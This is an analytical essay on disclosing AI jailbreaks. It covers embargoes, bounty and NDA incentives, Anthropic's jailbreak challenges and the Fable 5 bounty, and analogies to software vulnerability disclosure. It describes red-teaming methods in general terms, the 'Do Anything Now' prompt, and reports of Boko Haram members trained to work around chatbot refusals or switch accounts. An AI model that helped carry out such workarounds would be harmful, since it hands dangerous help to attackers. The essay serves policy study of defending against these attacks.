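Anthropic's latest disclosure policy for software gives the reformers a good argument for short embargoes. Anthropic cut its deadlines because when one AI model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It reports that such rediscoveries are becoming more common, and it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days. If AI systems are also getting better at finding jailbreaks, keeping a jailbreak secret will protect people for less and less time.

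However, Anthropic's evidence is about software, and rediscovery by one attacker is much less harmful than publication to everyone. Its policy also lets Anthropic agree on a longer timetable with the vendor when a flaw can't be fixed quickly, an exception that might fit many jailbreaks.

A deadline also needs somebody to enforce it. When Anthropic announced the shorter limits, it admitted that some serious flaws it had reported had passed its 90-day deadline without being disclosed. It gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. This may have been considerate, since many of them are probably volunteers, but it shows how easily a deadline can be missed even when the organization that set it has no product to protect.

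### A store of working jailbreaks

A clearinghouse that collected unfixed jailbreaks from every developer would be an attractive target for criminals and spies. They might learn how to get past every developer's safeguards from a single break-in, instead of only Claude's from a break-in at Anthropic.

Longpre and colleagues raise this danger themselves. They respond that FLARE-AI leaves distribution to the finder and doesn't store reports centrally, so there is no collection to steal. Their design also calls for encrypting reports in transit and giving public databases less technical detail than developers get. They concede that misuse remains possible but think the benefits of better coordination outweigh the risks.

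That answer works for a form but not for the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave have in mind, which would need to keep submissions while experts graded them. The two suggest that it could also host shared datasets for training classifiers. Even with FLARE-AI, every recipient gets its own copy, so a finder who sends a report to ten organizations has to trust the security of all ten.

The risk of a clearinghouse should be compared with how people handle jailbreaks now. Developers already hold large collections, including the roughly 16,000 red-teaming prompts that Anthropic used in one experiment, and the Forum's members apparently exchange theirs. CERT/CC has held details of unpatched software flaws for decades. A clearinghouse would add to the existing risk, but it could limit the increase by keeping full prompts only while it needed them and by telling most recipients just enough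 to test their own models. I think this objection is a strong reason to build a clearinghouse carefully and not let it keep everything forever. It is a weaker reason not to build one, because other companies' models also remain open to attack when nobody passes a jailbreak on.

### Who pays, and why developers would take part

Handling reports costs money even if finders aren't paid. In Knight (2026), *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, welcomed FLARE-AI but warned that such projects can attract large numbers of reports, many of them trivial. Security researchers who tested FLARE-AI also worried about jailbreaks that differ by only a few words, and suggested software to group them by meaning. Somebody would still have to judge the serious reports, and few people are qualified to say whether a chatbot's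 advice on growing a pathogen is correct.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want participating developers to fund the bounties. This is fair, since the developers benefit, but it could make the clearinghouse reluctant to offend the companies that support it. If developers paid for each severe jailbreak, they would also have a financial reason to argue that a jailbreak was minor. A flat annual fee would avoid the second problem.

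Government funding is another possibility. In June 2026, US Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of them. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill. Official backing would also address Chowdhury's other concern, that a reporting scheme needs a credible organization behind it, though the database would be another store of flaws to protect.

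It's less obvious why developers would agree to any of this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers would hear about more jailbreaks, and sooner, before an attacker used them. They could also share defenses quickly and would be less exposed to a sudden scandal on social media. But Anthropic and OpenAI already get some of these benefits from their bounties without giving up control over publication. A developer may also fear that a written record of known jailbreaks would help people sue it.

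Barton-Cooper and Gleave's own account of Anthropic suggests that the benefits may not be enough to persuade developers. Anthropic's program for hacking jailbreaks is much more open than its biology bounty. They attribute this to government pressure over Fable 5 and doubt that the severity of the risk explains it. If they are right, other developers may also wait until someone forces them to be more open.

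In software, much of that force came from finders who would publish whether or not the vendor cooperated. Transluce uses the same leverage when it reserves the right to give uncooperative companies no warning. Developers can avoid this pressure by having finders sign an NDA before they start looking, and the promise of $35,000 or $50,000 gives finders a good reason to sign. Finders would have a reason to refuse the NDA if a clearinghouse paid comparable rewards and let them speak when the embargo ended.

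## Whether publishing a jailbreak helps attackers more than defenders

Pliny, Anthropic and the reformers disagree partly about values, but much of their dispute is about a factual question, whether publishing a jailbreak helps attackers more than defenders. Publishing helps both, and the balance varies by jailbreak. It depends on how likely others are to find the same jailbreak, how quickly the developer can block it, how many other models it works on, how much uplift it gives, and how many would-be attackers lack the skill to find their own.

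An odd phrasing might get a publisher's chatbot to name the murderer in a novel, which it must never do. Posting that phrasing reveals very little if any reader would find it within minutes, but it would spoil many novels for readers if only one in ten thousand would find it and the publisher needs a month to block it.

### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which security specialists were arguing over by June 2004, makes the argument that is most uncomfortable for people who hunt for software flaws. Rescorla imagines a researcher who is the first person to discover a flaw. If the researcher tells the vendor, the vendor announces a fix, and attackers learn of the flaw at the same moment as everyone else. They then break into the machines of people who are slow to update. We can label the damage from those break-ins *C*pub.

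If the researcher stays silent, an attacker may find the flaw independently. The attacker then exploits it privately, causing harm *C*priv, until somebody notices and the public phase begins anyway.

| | No attacker finds the flaw | An attacker finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher tells the vendor | *C*pub | *C*pub |
| Researcher stays silent | 0 | *C*priv + *C*pub |

Let *p* be the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, and let *C*priv and *C*pub be the costs of the private and public phases. Telling the vendor reduces the expected cost only when *p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) is greater than *C*pub. If the public phase would cost $1 million and the private phase $250,000, the researcher should tell the vendor only if an attacker has more than an 80% chance of finding the flaw.

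Rescorla estimated *p* from ICAT, a public database of software flaws. If people were using up the supply of flaws in a program, they should find fewer as the program aged, and a flaw that one person had found would probably be found again. Rescorla calculated how old each of 1,391 flaws was when it was found. Among flaws introduced in each year from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline with age. Under the assumptions most favorable to flaw-hunting, the supply halved about every two and a half years. But the data were also consistent with no decline at all, as would be expected if the supply was practically endless and two people rarely found the same flaw.

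Rescorla argued that even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, people would rather suffer the harm later than now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, telling the vendor is worthwhile only if the damage would be at least 12% worse when an attacker finds the flaw first. Rescorla thought this unlikely.

Critics went for the estimate of *p*. One replied on a mailing list that the bugs he found were very much the ones other people found, and Rescorla conceded that rediscovery "hasn't received enough study". Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, later examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer, against earlier estimates of 1% to 9%. The rate was 21.9% for Android in 2016 and 2017. This is much more than Rescorla's gloomiest case, but it does not overturn the argument. With *p* at 12.7%, the private phase would have to cost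 almost seven times as much as the public one before telling the vendor paid off. (The true *p* may be higher, since attackers who find a flaw don't usually announce it.)

The bigger problem with applying Rescorla's argument to jailbreaks is that it assumes a researcher must either keep a flaw secret or have it fixed and announced at the same time. Rescorla admits in a footnote that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it, but doubts that software companies can, because attackers can find the flaw by studying the patch. The developer of a hosted AI model can fix a flaw without revealing it, because it changes a classifier on its own servers and customers download nothing that an attacker could study. Rescorla's argument therefore supports telling the developer about a jailbreak at once, but publishing it would have to be justified by some other benefit.

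Rescorla also limited the argument to new examples of known types of flaw, and thought research into new types might well be worthwhile. Rando makes a similar distinction in his complaint about jailbreak papers.

### What vendors and attackers did after disclosure

Publication may embarrass vendors into acting. Rescorla left out this possible benefit for lack of good evidence, but some appeared later. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) measured how long vendors took to release patches, using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster.

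Attackers respond to disclosure too. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared attacks on secret flaws, public but unpatched flaws, and patched flaws. On average, patched flaws attracted the most attacks. Attacks fell when a vendor patched a flaw that was already public, but spiked and then slowly declined when it patched a secret one, presumably because attackers could learn from the patch where the flaw was.

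*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares flaws released through full disclosure with those released through more limited channels. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner and reached more of the possible targets, especially when defenders had many other flaws to deal with, but the total volume of attacks was the same. Advocates of openness can fairly cite the equal volume, although the study compares two ways of disclosing a flaw and can't show what would have happened if nobody had disclosed it.

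Some of these findings apply to jailbreaks better than others. The spike after a patch should be much smaller for a hosted model, because there is no patch for attackers to reverse-engineer. The head start that full disclosure gives attackers should be at least as large, because using a jailbreak may only require pasting in some text. Fear of embarrassment probably motivates AI companies much as it does software vendors, but publication isn't the only way to put pressure on them. According to CNAS, when Anthropic did not immediately fix the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. This gave Anthropic a strong reason to build a new classifier, whether or not the prompt was public.

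Hurrying a developer can also make the fix worse. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, which models how long a vendor's protected period should be, assumes that the deadline affects the quality of the patch as well as its speed. The AI equivalent of a poor patch is a classifier that blocks many harmless requests along with the jailbreak.

### Why AI research may differ from software

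In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the actual model. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their version to show that withholding the model was futile.

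In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that the critics had been too quick to borrow their conclusions from software security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a patch is usually a complete fix that is easy to write and distribute. In other fields, a remedy may be expensive or may not exist. In 2003, a researcher infuriated locksmiths by publishing a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

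Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI is often more like a flaw in a physical lock than a flaw in software, because it can't easily be patched. When they wrote, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and a patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They offer a framework with examples, not measurements, and deliberately leave out benefits of openness unrelated to security.

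Their most useful idea for jailbreaks is the "Goldilocks zone", the group of people skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it. Publication makes the most difference to this group, because experts already have the knowledge and less skilled people can't use it. The size of the zone depends on what the finder publishes. A working prompt extends it to nearly anyone who can type, while a general description helps only people who can turn it into a prompt or have software that can.

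Shevlane and Dafoe also object to two common arguments. The first is that the best attackers will manage without help. Pliny makes this argument when he says that seasoned attackers simply switch models. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should count all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. The second argument is that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They reply that every researcher can use this excuse, so a researcher should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This second reply weakens part of the justification that Zou and colleagues gave in 2023, though not the part about attackers finding the method for themselves.

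Jailbreaks partly fit both sides of their comparison. Blocking a jailbreak of a hosted model is even easier than distributing a software patch, but the underlying weakness may remain, as it did with the locks. The danger outside the model may also remain, since someone who has already used a jailbreak to learn how to make a nerve agent will still know how after the prompt is blocked.

### How many people could find it themselves

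Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in 2026 that research by one of them had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Specialists can also beat much stronger defenses. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a new way to find jailbreaks without seeing a model's internal workings. According to CNAS, the institute later broke Fable 5's safeguards within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

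Most people are much less skilled at finding jailbreaks than the institute's testers. Very few participants in Anthropic's public challenge beat every question, even though all of them had chosen to spend time attacking a chatbot. A strongly defended model therefore has a few potential attackers who can find a universal jailbreak quickly and many more who would probably never find one.

Better safeguards make publishing a jailbreak more dangerous. If a model already has hundreds of easy jailbreaks, posting one more changes little, and customers and regulators benefit from learning that the model is so weak. But when nearly everyone has failed to jailbreak a model, working prompts are scarce, and posting one gives thousands of people something they could not have found on their own. Full publication is therefore hardest to justify for the most impressive jailbreaks.

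The jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe came from public methods, so earlier publication helped the people who built them. Those people were researchers, but an equally patient attacker could have read the same material. Anyone who publishes a new general method, as opposed to a specific prompt, should expect other people to combine it with old ones.

### How long a published jailbreak stays useful

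Early chatbot jailbreaks took little ingenuity. CNAS describes "Do Anything Now", a block of text from around ChatGPT's launch that people could add to almost any forbidden request, on subjects from hacking to weapons. Results from that period are a poor guide to models protected by classifiers.

For recent models, developers hold most of the relevant information. Anthropic's 2025 estimates of its repair times ranged from days to months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. But FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave runs, tests models for several developers before release. It finds that the developers dispute how severe its results are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee to act on any particular finding. If developers treat well-connected testers this way, an unknown person who finds a jailbreak can't count on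 a quick fix.

How much the delay before a fix matters depends on what the attacker is doing. An amateur trying to build a biological weapon would probably have weeks of questions, so blocking the jailbreak after a week would cut them off partway through, unless they had asked everything at once, which is what Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry about. Someone who wants help breaking into a company's network might need only an afternoon. A quick fix therefore protects less against hacking than against biological weapons, although the worst outcome with biological weapons is far worse.

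A jailbreak that works on several companies' models stays useful to attackers until the last of those companies blocks it, which may take a long time if one of them doesn't respond to reports. Anthropic's many-shot attack and the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's 2025 note all worked on several companies' models. But a jailbreak that works on one model won't necessarily work on another. The public techniques that produced many universal jailbreaks in two of the four models did not produce nearly as many in the other two. Someone who finds a jailbreak can check whether it transfers by trying it on other leading models before publishing, which takes minutes.

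### Boko Haram and other documented misuse

People who favor secrecy can now point to real attackers who use jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention Russian cybercriminals and cite reports that the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models. The Boko Haram reports go back to one study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria.

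HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* (2026) reports, based on interviews, that foreign operatives visited the camps of one Boko Haram faction between 2023 and 2025, bringing laptops and teaching selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak AI models. One session drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. When a model refused a request, the trained members worked around the refusal, asked their trainers for help or switched accounts. "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions", one former commander said. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, both main factions set up specialist units of five to 20 people to run the tools.

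Former members said AI helped the group make more powerful explosives and coordinate attacks better. Juelich did not measure how much AI helped, and she does not claim that it enabled any attack the group could not have carried out without it. She also did not test whether the same tricks work against the latest safeguards. Some of the questions were about general information that a model might have given anyone.

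The jailbreak methods spread through visiting instructors and follow-up support, the same routes that had already carried weapons skills and drone tactics. A rule against posting jailbreaks on social media would not have closed those routes. But HSToday's account does not establish whether the instructors invented the methods or copied them from the internet.

Other extremists seem to rely on each other. DW, the German broadcaster, quotes researchers who have watched extremists on the messaging app Telegram share prompts, discuss how to get chatbots to give the answers they want, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. A member who has a working jailbreak can share it with everyone in the channel. Shevlane and Dafoe list such sharing as a reason to discount the harm of publication, because attackers would have got the knowledge anyway. But sharing can also make publication more harmful,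 because one reader can pass a prompt to hundreds of people who would never have looked for it.

This evidence shows that some terrorists are sophisticated enough to make use of jailbreaks. The Boko Haram commanders needed someone to teach them, but could then apply what they learned. The evidence doesn't show that a particular public jailbreak led to a particular attack.

### Open-weight models

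The balance between helping attackers and helping defenders changes for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer can't repair copies already in circulation, so a jailbreak may work for as long as anyone keeps using them.

A competent attacker who has a model's weights can already change or remove its safeguards, so a published jailbreak gives them hardly anything, which weakens the case for never publishing one. The jailbreak mainly helps people who can run a downloaded model but not modify it, or who use the model through a website that somebody else runs.

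Defenders have a stronger claim to be told about jailbreaks when the model is open-weight. A company that builds a customer-service tool on such a model is responsible for its own filters, and it can't add the right ones if it doesn't know what gets through. It may also want to choose another model. The original developer often can't reach these companies, so a private report to the developer doesn't inform most of the people who could act. In this respect, an open-weight jailbreak is more like a flaw in widely used software, which thousands of administrators learn about through publication.

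An embargo still has some use. Large hosting companies can put new filters in front of the model if someone warns them first, and the finder can check in the meantime whether the prompt also works on hosted models. If it does, the finder should treat it as a jailbreak of those models too. The finder can't wait for a complete fix, because there won't be one. After a few weeks, the finder can publish a prompt that extracts harmless or easily found material. A prompt that gets an open-weight model to give real help with a biological weapon should probably stay private indefinitely, even though skilled attackers don't need it, because the damage from publishing it would be permanent.

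### AI and the shrinking embargo

The deciding factor in Rescorla's formula is the chance that an attacker will find the same flaw. Software maintainers now have reason to think that AI has sharply raised that chance. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for large open-source projects, started a discussion called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* on the oss-security mailing list. Stanley's projects were getting a constant stream of reports from people using AI to look for flaws, and Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws with AI and to stop handling such reports in secret.

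Tarreau (2026) wrote that "Embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. A determined attacker with a small model could find the same flaws as a researcher with a large one by running it more times. Bachmeyer (2026) quoted a member of Red Hat's cryptography team who was seeing several independent finders report the same issue. By late May, maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several DNS servers (which translate internet names into addresses) seemed to agree (Coopersmith, 2026).

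Others did not. Dahlman (2026) distinguished between a flaw found with a free model on a small home computer and one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find. Dahlman added that AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws much more than their repair, so dropping embargoes would only interrupt maintainers who were already overloaded. A participant writing as ROI AI (2026) had sent about a dozen reports to OpenStack, one of Stanley's projects, and had not heard that any was a duplicate. OpenStack had made one of the reports public, and ROI AI would not have sent it if they had known that would happen. This is a real drawback of short embargoes, and maintainers won't see it in their own figures because they can't count reports that people decide not to send.

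Stanley explained in a later message that the projects already capped embargoes at 90 days, and that their processes for handling reports in private were "bursting at the seams". Part of the case against embargoes was therefore about workload, which is little evidence of how fast attackers rediscover flaws.

An embargo can also fail if someone leaks the report, and Dahlman advised maintainers to assume that any recipient might. Each additional developer a finder warns about a jailbreak slightly raises that risk.

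For jailbreaks, the lesson is mainly about speed. When Tarreau abandons an embargo, he releases the fix at once, but he doesn't publish attack code and he leaves unneeded details out of the public notes. The equivalent for an AI developer is to block a jailbreak within days and warn competitors the same afternoon, neither of which requires posting the prompt. AI raises the risk on both sides of Rescorla's formula, because attackers can rediscover more of what is withheld and can turn a published description into a working attack more quickly. The maintainers' experience is strong evidence against a jailbreak embargo that lasts for years, but it does not show that immediate publication is safe.

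### Which jailbreaks to publish, and what nobody outside can count

The evidence favors publishing a jailbreak in full when it gives little or no uplift, whichever model it works on. If a prompt only makes a chatbot swear or repeat what is in an encyclopedia, attackers gain nothing important from it, and publishing it lets other researchers check the claim. The evidence also favors disclosing the existence and general type of almost any jailbreak once the developer has blocked it and the finder has checked that it fails on other leading models. The case for publishing is strongest where easy jailbreaks are plentiful, because it shows the public that the safeguards are poor without telling attackers much they couldn't have worked out.

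Publishing a working universal prompt for biological or chemical weapons on a well-defended model helps attackers more than defenders. Few people could find such a prompt themselves, but many could copy it, and the developer can fix the model without the public's help. The same is true of a prompt that one company has blocked but another has not. The balance is more even for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Attackers can use them quickly, which is a reason to wait for the fix before publishing. But the wait should arguably be short, because the defenders who need to prepare are spread across thousands of organizations.

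These judgments rest on a good deal of inference because the most important data are missing. We don't know how many people use a published jailbreak who would not otherwise have had one, or how long it works for them. Economists studying software could count attacks before and after disclosure, but attempts to jailbreak a hosted model are recorded in the developer's own logs. A developer could search those logs for a prompt posted online, count the accounts that tried it each day, and record when it stopped working and how soon a modified version succeeded. It could publish the totals without revealing the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for part of this data, the repair times for each model. With figures for even twenty public jailbreaks, finders could judge the harm of posting another one better than they can from the analogy with software.

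## How bounties and confidentiality contracts change what researchers share

Someone who finds a jailbreak probably considers money, credit and contract worries when deciding what to do with it, as well as whether publishing it would help attackers more than defenders. A bug bounty changes the first three. Its rules also affect which jailbreaks people look for, and therefore which ones the public hears about.

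### Five rules and what they reward

Paying only for universal jailbreaks encourages researchers to look for general methods, which suits a developer worried about biological weapons. But someone with a narrow jailbreak has no financial reason to report it. They can post it, or keep it and hope to combine it with something else. A researcher who can get a model to answer six of ten test questions does best financially by telling nobody until they can get the other four. Smaller awards for partial success, which Anthropic and OpenAI both allow for, reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

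A bounty's narrow scope can also exclude serious reports. Futurism describes two researchers, Fire and Rokach, who say they warned the developers of several leading models about a universal jailbreak. Some developers did not reply, and others said their bounties did not cover it.

**Paying only the first finder** encourages researchers to report a complete jailbreak before a rival does, so the developer learns of it sooner. But finders also stop sharing what they learn with each other, and the runner-up earns nothing, even for an entirely different jailbreak that the developer would still want to fix. The runner-up then does best by publishing the jailbreak or saving it for the next contest. If an NDA also covers unpaid findings, the runner-up can't publish and is left with saving it. Announcing a contest's opening day encourages hoarding too, since anyone who finds a jailbreak a month early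 has a reason to wait.

When a bounty program vets applicants, researchers have a reason to publish jailbreaks before they apply. When Anthropic recruited for a private program in May 2025, it wanted experienced red teamers or people with "demonstrated expertise in identifying jailbreaks". A newcomer can most easily demonstrate that by publishing a few jailbreaks or doing well in an open contest. Anthropic limited entry so that it could give participants timely feedback, which is reasonable, since most people who try to jailbreak a well-defended model fail. But the bounty gives people who are turned away no reason to keep their jailbreaks private, because they can't collect it.

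When the grading rubric is hidden, researchers can't be sure how good their jailbreaks are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a flaw one developer puts in its top category "might barely raise an eyebrow with another". Researchers may spend days drawing out more detail than the grader requires, or abandon a jailbreak that would have passed. If they can resubmit, they learn to satisfy the grader, which isn't quite the same as extracting dangerous information. Developers have a reason to hide parts of the rubric, since a full one for weapons questions would be sensitive, but a prize is worth less to people who can't tell whether they would win it.

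When a bounty program requires an NDA to enter, researchers give up the right to publish before they know what publishing would be worth. The security developer who blogs as mjg59 argues that a company should never ask for an NDA before it commits to a specific payment. A jailbreak bounty can't set a price for a discovery nobody has made yet, but it could guarantee a minimum payment for any discovery that meets stated criteria. An NDA as broad as OpenAI's, which covers every prompt, also hides failed attempts, so outsiders can't learn how hard the model was to break and other researchers waste time repeating them.

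### An illustrative example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the rules interact. Suppose a finder has a universal jailbreak, and publishing it would be worth $15,000 to them in credit and later work. A developer offers a $50,000 prize under a permanent NDA. The finder thinks there is a 20% chance the developer will accept the jailbreak, so reporting it is worth $10,000 on average (0.2 × $50,000). That is less than publishing would be worth, so the finder publishes.

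The NDA costs the finder the $15,000 whether or not they win. Reporting would be worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance exceeded 30% ($15,000 ÷ $50,000).

Now suppose the developer replaces the NDA with an embargo of a few months, and publication keeps 80% of its value after the wait. The finder can expect $10,000 from the prize and $12,000 from publishing later, so reporting is now worth $22,000 and the finder reports.

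More generally, let *q* be the chance of acceptance, *P* the prize, *V* the value of publishing now, and *s* the share of that value left after reporting. Reporting is worth more than publishing now when *qP* + *sV* > *V*, or *q* > (1 − *s*)*V* ÷ *P*. The table compares four sets of terms.

| Terms | Value of reporting at a 20% chance | Chance needed for reporting to beat publishing |
|---|---|---|
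| $25,000 and a permanent NDA | $5,000 | More than 60% |
| $50,000 and a permanent NDA | $10,000 | More than 30% |
| $50,000 and an embargo | $22,000 | More than 6% |
| $50,000 and an NDA that lapses on rejection | $22,000 | Any chance at all |

Raising the prize from $25,000 to $50,000, as OpenAI did in July 2026, does not change this finder's decision. A developer that kept the permanent NDA would need to offer $110,000 to make reporting as attractive as it is under the embargo.

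The reform in the last row may be the easiest. If the NDA lapses when the developer rejects a jailbreak, the finder either wins the prize or regains the right to publish, and so loses little except time by trying for the prize. The developer would have to either pay for a jailbreak or let the finder talk about it, which would discourage it from grading too harshly. It could reasonably ask for an exception when it rejects a jailbreak that still works, such as a duplicate of one it is already fixing, but an embargo would be enough for those cases.

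The example also suggests that permanent NDAs skew which jailbreaks become public. Finders who are confident of winning sign the NDA and don't publish, while those with weaker jailbreaks do. People who follow the published jailbreaks may then conclude that a model's safeguards are stronger than they are. If the rubric is hidden, finders can't judge their chances well, which reduces this effect but probably doesn't eliminate it.

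This calculation omits many factors. The finder in the example already has the jailbreak, but the biology bounties require researchers to sign a confidentiality contract before they start searching, so a real finder is choosing which terms to work under for months. Participants in Anthropic's program get free access to the model and may tell people they are in the program, which makes reporting more attractive. Someone else might publish the same jailbreak during an embargo, a second developer or a criminal might offer money for it, and the finder might prefer a modest but reliable income to a small chance of a large prize. Legal risk could also favor either choice.

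The example's biggest omission is the finder's conscience. Many finders would never post a working prompt for biological weapons, whatever it earned them, and some would report it without payment. The example also leaves out the harm to everyone else. If publishing a jailbreak would be dangerous, the developer should worry that its contract makes publishing the better-paid choice.

### What Anthropic's bounty rounds found

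Anthropic has run several rounds on different terms and has published very different amounts about them.

| Round | Who could enter, and for what | Reported effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private program, 2024 | Invited finders; up to $15,000 | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | Anyone; first prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 | 339 participants, over 300,000 chats, about 3,700 hours | Four entries passed all eight levels; $55,000 paid |
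| Private program, May 2025 | Invited finders; up to $25,000 | Not given in the announcement | Not given in the announcement |
| Fable 5 bounty, reported in June 2026 | Outside finders | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |

Anthropic announced the first of these rounds in August 2024 and published the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, and nobody did in two months. The 183 participants counted as active had all made some effort, since each had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times. But the prototype they attacked also refused too many harmless questions, which made it easier to defend, and it cost a lot to run. Anthropic acknowledged that such a system might not be practical.

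The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entries did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four used a universal jailbreak. It considered another's jailbreak borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and fed the model parts of the last answer. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

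Anthropic initially offered no cash prize but added two on the third day: $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different entrants won these, and Anthropic then chose to pay two other entrants a further $25,000 between them. Those two could not have counted on the money when deciding whether to keep going. In all, Anthropic paid about $15 for each hour the 339 participants spent.

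HackerOne's count of 339 participants includes only people who passed at least one level. Anthropic counted 13,960 people who tried the challenge, in more than 800,000 chats. The success rate was therefore about 1.2% among people who had shown some skill and about 0.03% among everyone who tried. The 0.03% rate gives some indication of how casual users would do, but the 1.2% rate is more relevant to a determined attacker.

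The challenge was easier than a real attack because participants had a grader to check their answers and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. The automated grader wrongly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% on the fourth question, although Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of all outcomes. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped one level short. It published these errors, the winners' names and the broad types of technique that had worked, so a company can evidently reveal a lot about a bounty without publishing the prompts.

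The May 2025 program tested newer classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it closed, Anthropic moved its participants to a continuing program for Claude Opus 4 but added no results to the announcement. The continuing program uncovered universal jailbreaks, including some that Anthropic was slow to fix.

By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that an outside bounty it ran before releasing Fable 5 lasted more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. Other outside testers also found no critical way past the safeguards.

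### What outsiders can conclude when the data stay private

Fable 5 went 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with a large improvement over the 2025 safeguard but also with no improvement. The 2025 public challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak and one borderline one in about 3,700 hours. The clear one alone implies an average of 0.27 per 1,000 hours. If discoveries arrive at random, a safeguard no stronger than the 2025 one would then have about a 76% chance (e to the power −0.27) of lasting 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. Counting the borderline one too lowers the chance to about 58%.

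This calculation treats all hours of work as equal, but a thousand hours from the 20 best jailbreakers in the world would be strong evidence, while a thousand from curious beginners would be almost none. To judge the result, outsiders would need to know who took part, what they had to extract, how large the reward was and how close anyone came. The result also covers only people who accepted the terms, and those who refused to sign an NDA may include some of the people most likely to succeed.

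Independent tests are less reassuring. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK's AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it tested, though the effort required had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. The institute later got past Fable 5's safeguards too. According to VKTR, Anthropic acknowledged at Fable 5's launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is likely impossible.

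Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bounty program 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. This does not contradict Anthropic, since a working jailbreak need not be universal or dangerous, and 0DIN has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses. Hall's other figures support Anthropic's claim to have improved. 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8, compared with the 11 for Fable 5.

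Anthropic was more cautious about the next version, Fable 5.1, writing that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". That finding depends on what counts as critical and how hard people looked. Without the underlying data, outsiders can reasonably treat these statements as honest reports of what Anthropic saw, but not as measurements of how hard its models are to jailbreak.

### NDAs in software bounties

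Software companies used bounties to influence disclosure long before AI developers did. Netscape, which made an early web browser, started one in 1995 partly to control uncoordinated disclosure of bugs. Most software bounties now run on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which supply both the rules and the researchers who look for bugs.

Some companies now direct all reports of flaws to a bounty platform and accept them only from people who agree to confidentiality, which may be permanent. The lawyer Kendra Albert argued in *Everything Old Is New Again*, a talk at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, that these rules can undo the bargain behind coordinated disclosure, because the company gets the finder's silence without having to fix anything by a particular date. Albert argues that such restrictions are not always enforceable and wants platforms to ban agreements that require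 non-disclosure.

binreaper (2026), in *The Disclosure Gap*, reached a similar conclusion after comparing the policies of HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Intigriti, YesWeHack and Zerocopter with independent standards for coordinated disclosure. On most of the five, binreaper writes, a vendor that fails to fix a flaw faces no consequence, while the finder must still keep quiet. This is one blogger's reading of the policies, but some of the terms are easy to check. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* forbid finders to tell outsiders that a private program even exists.

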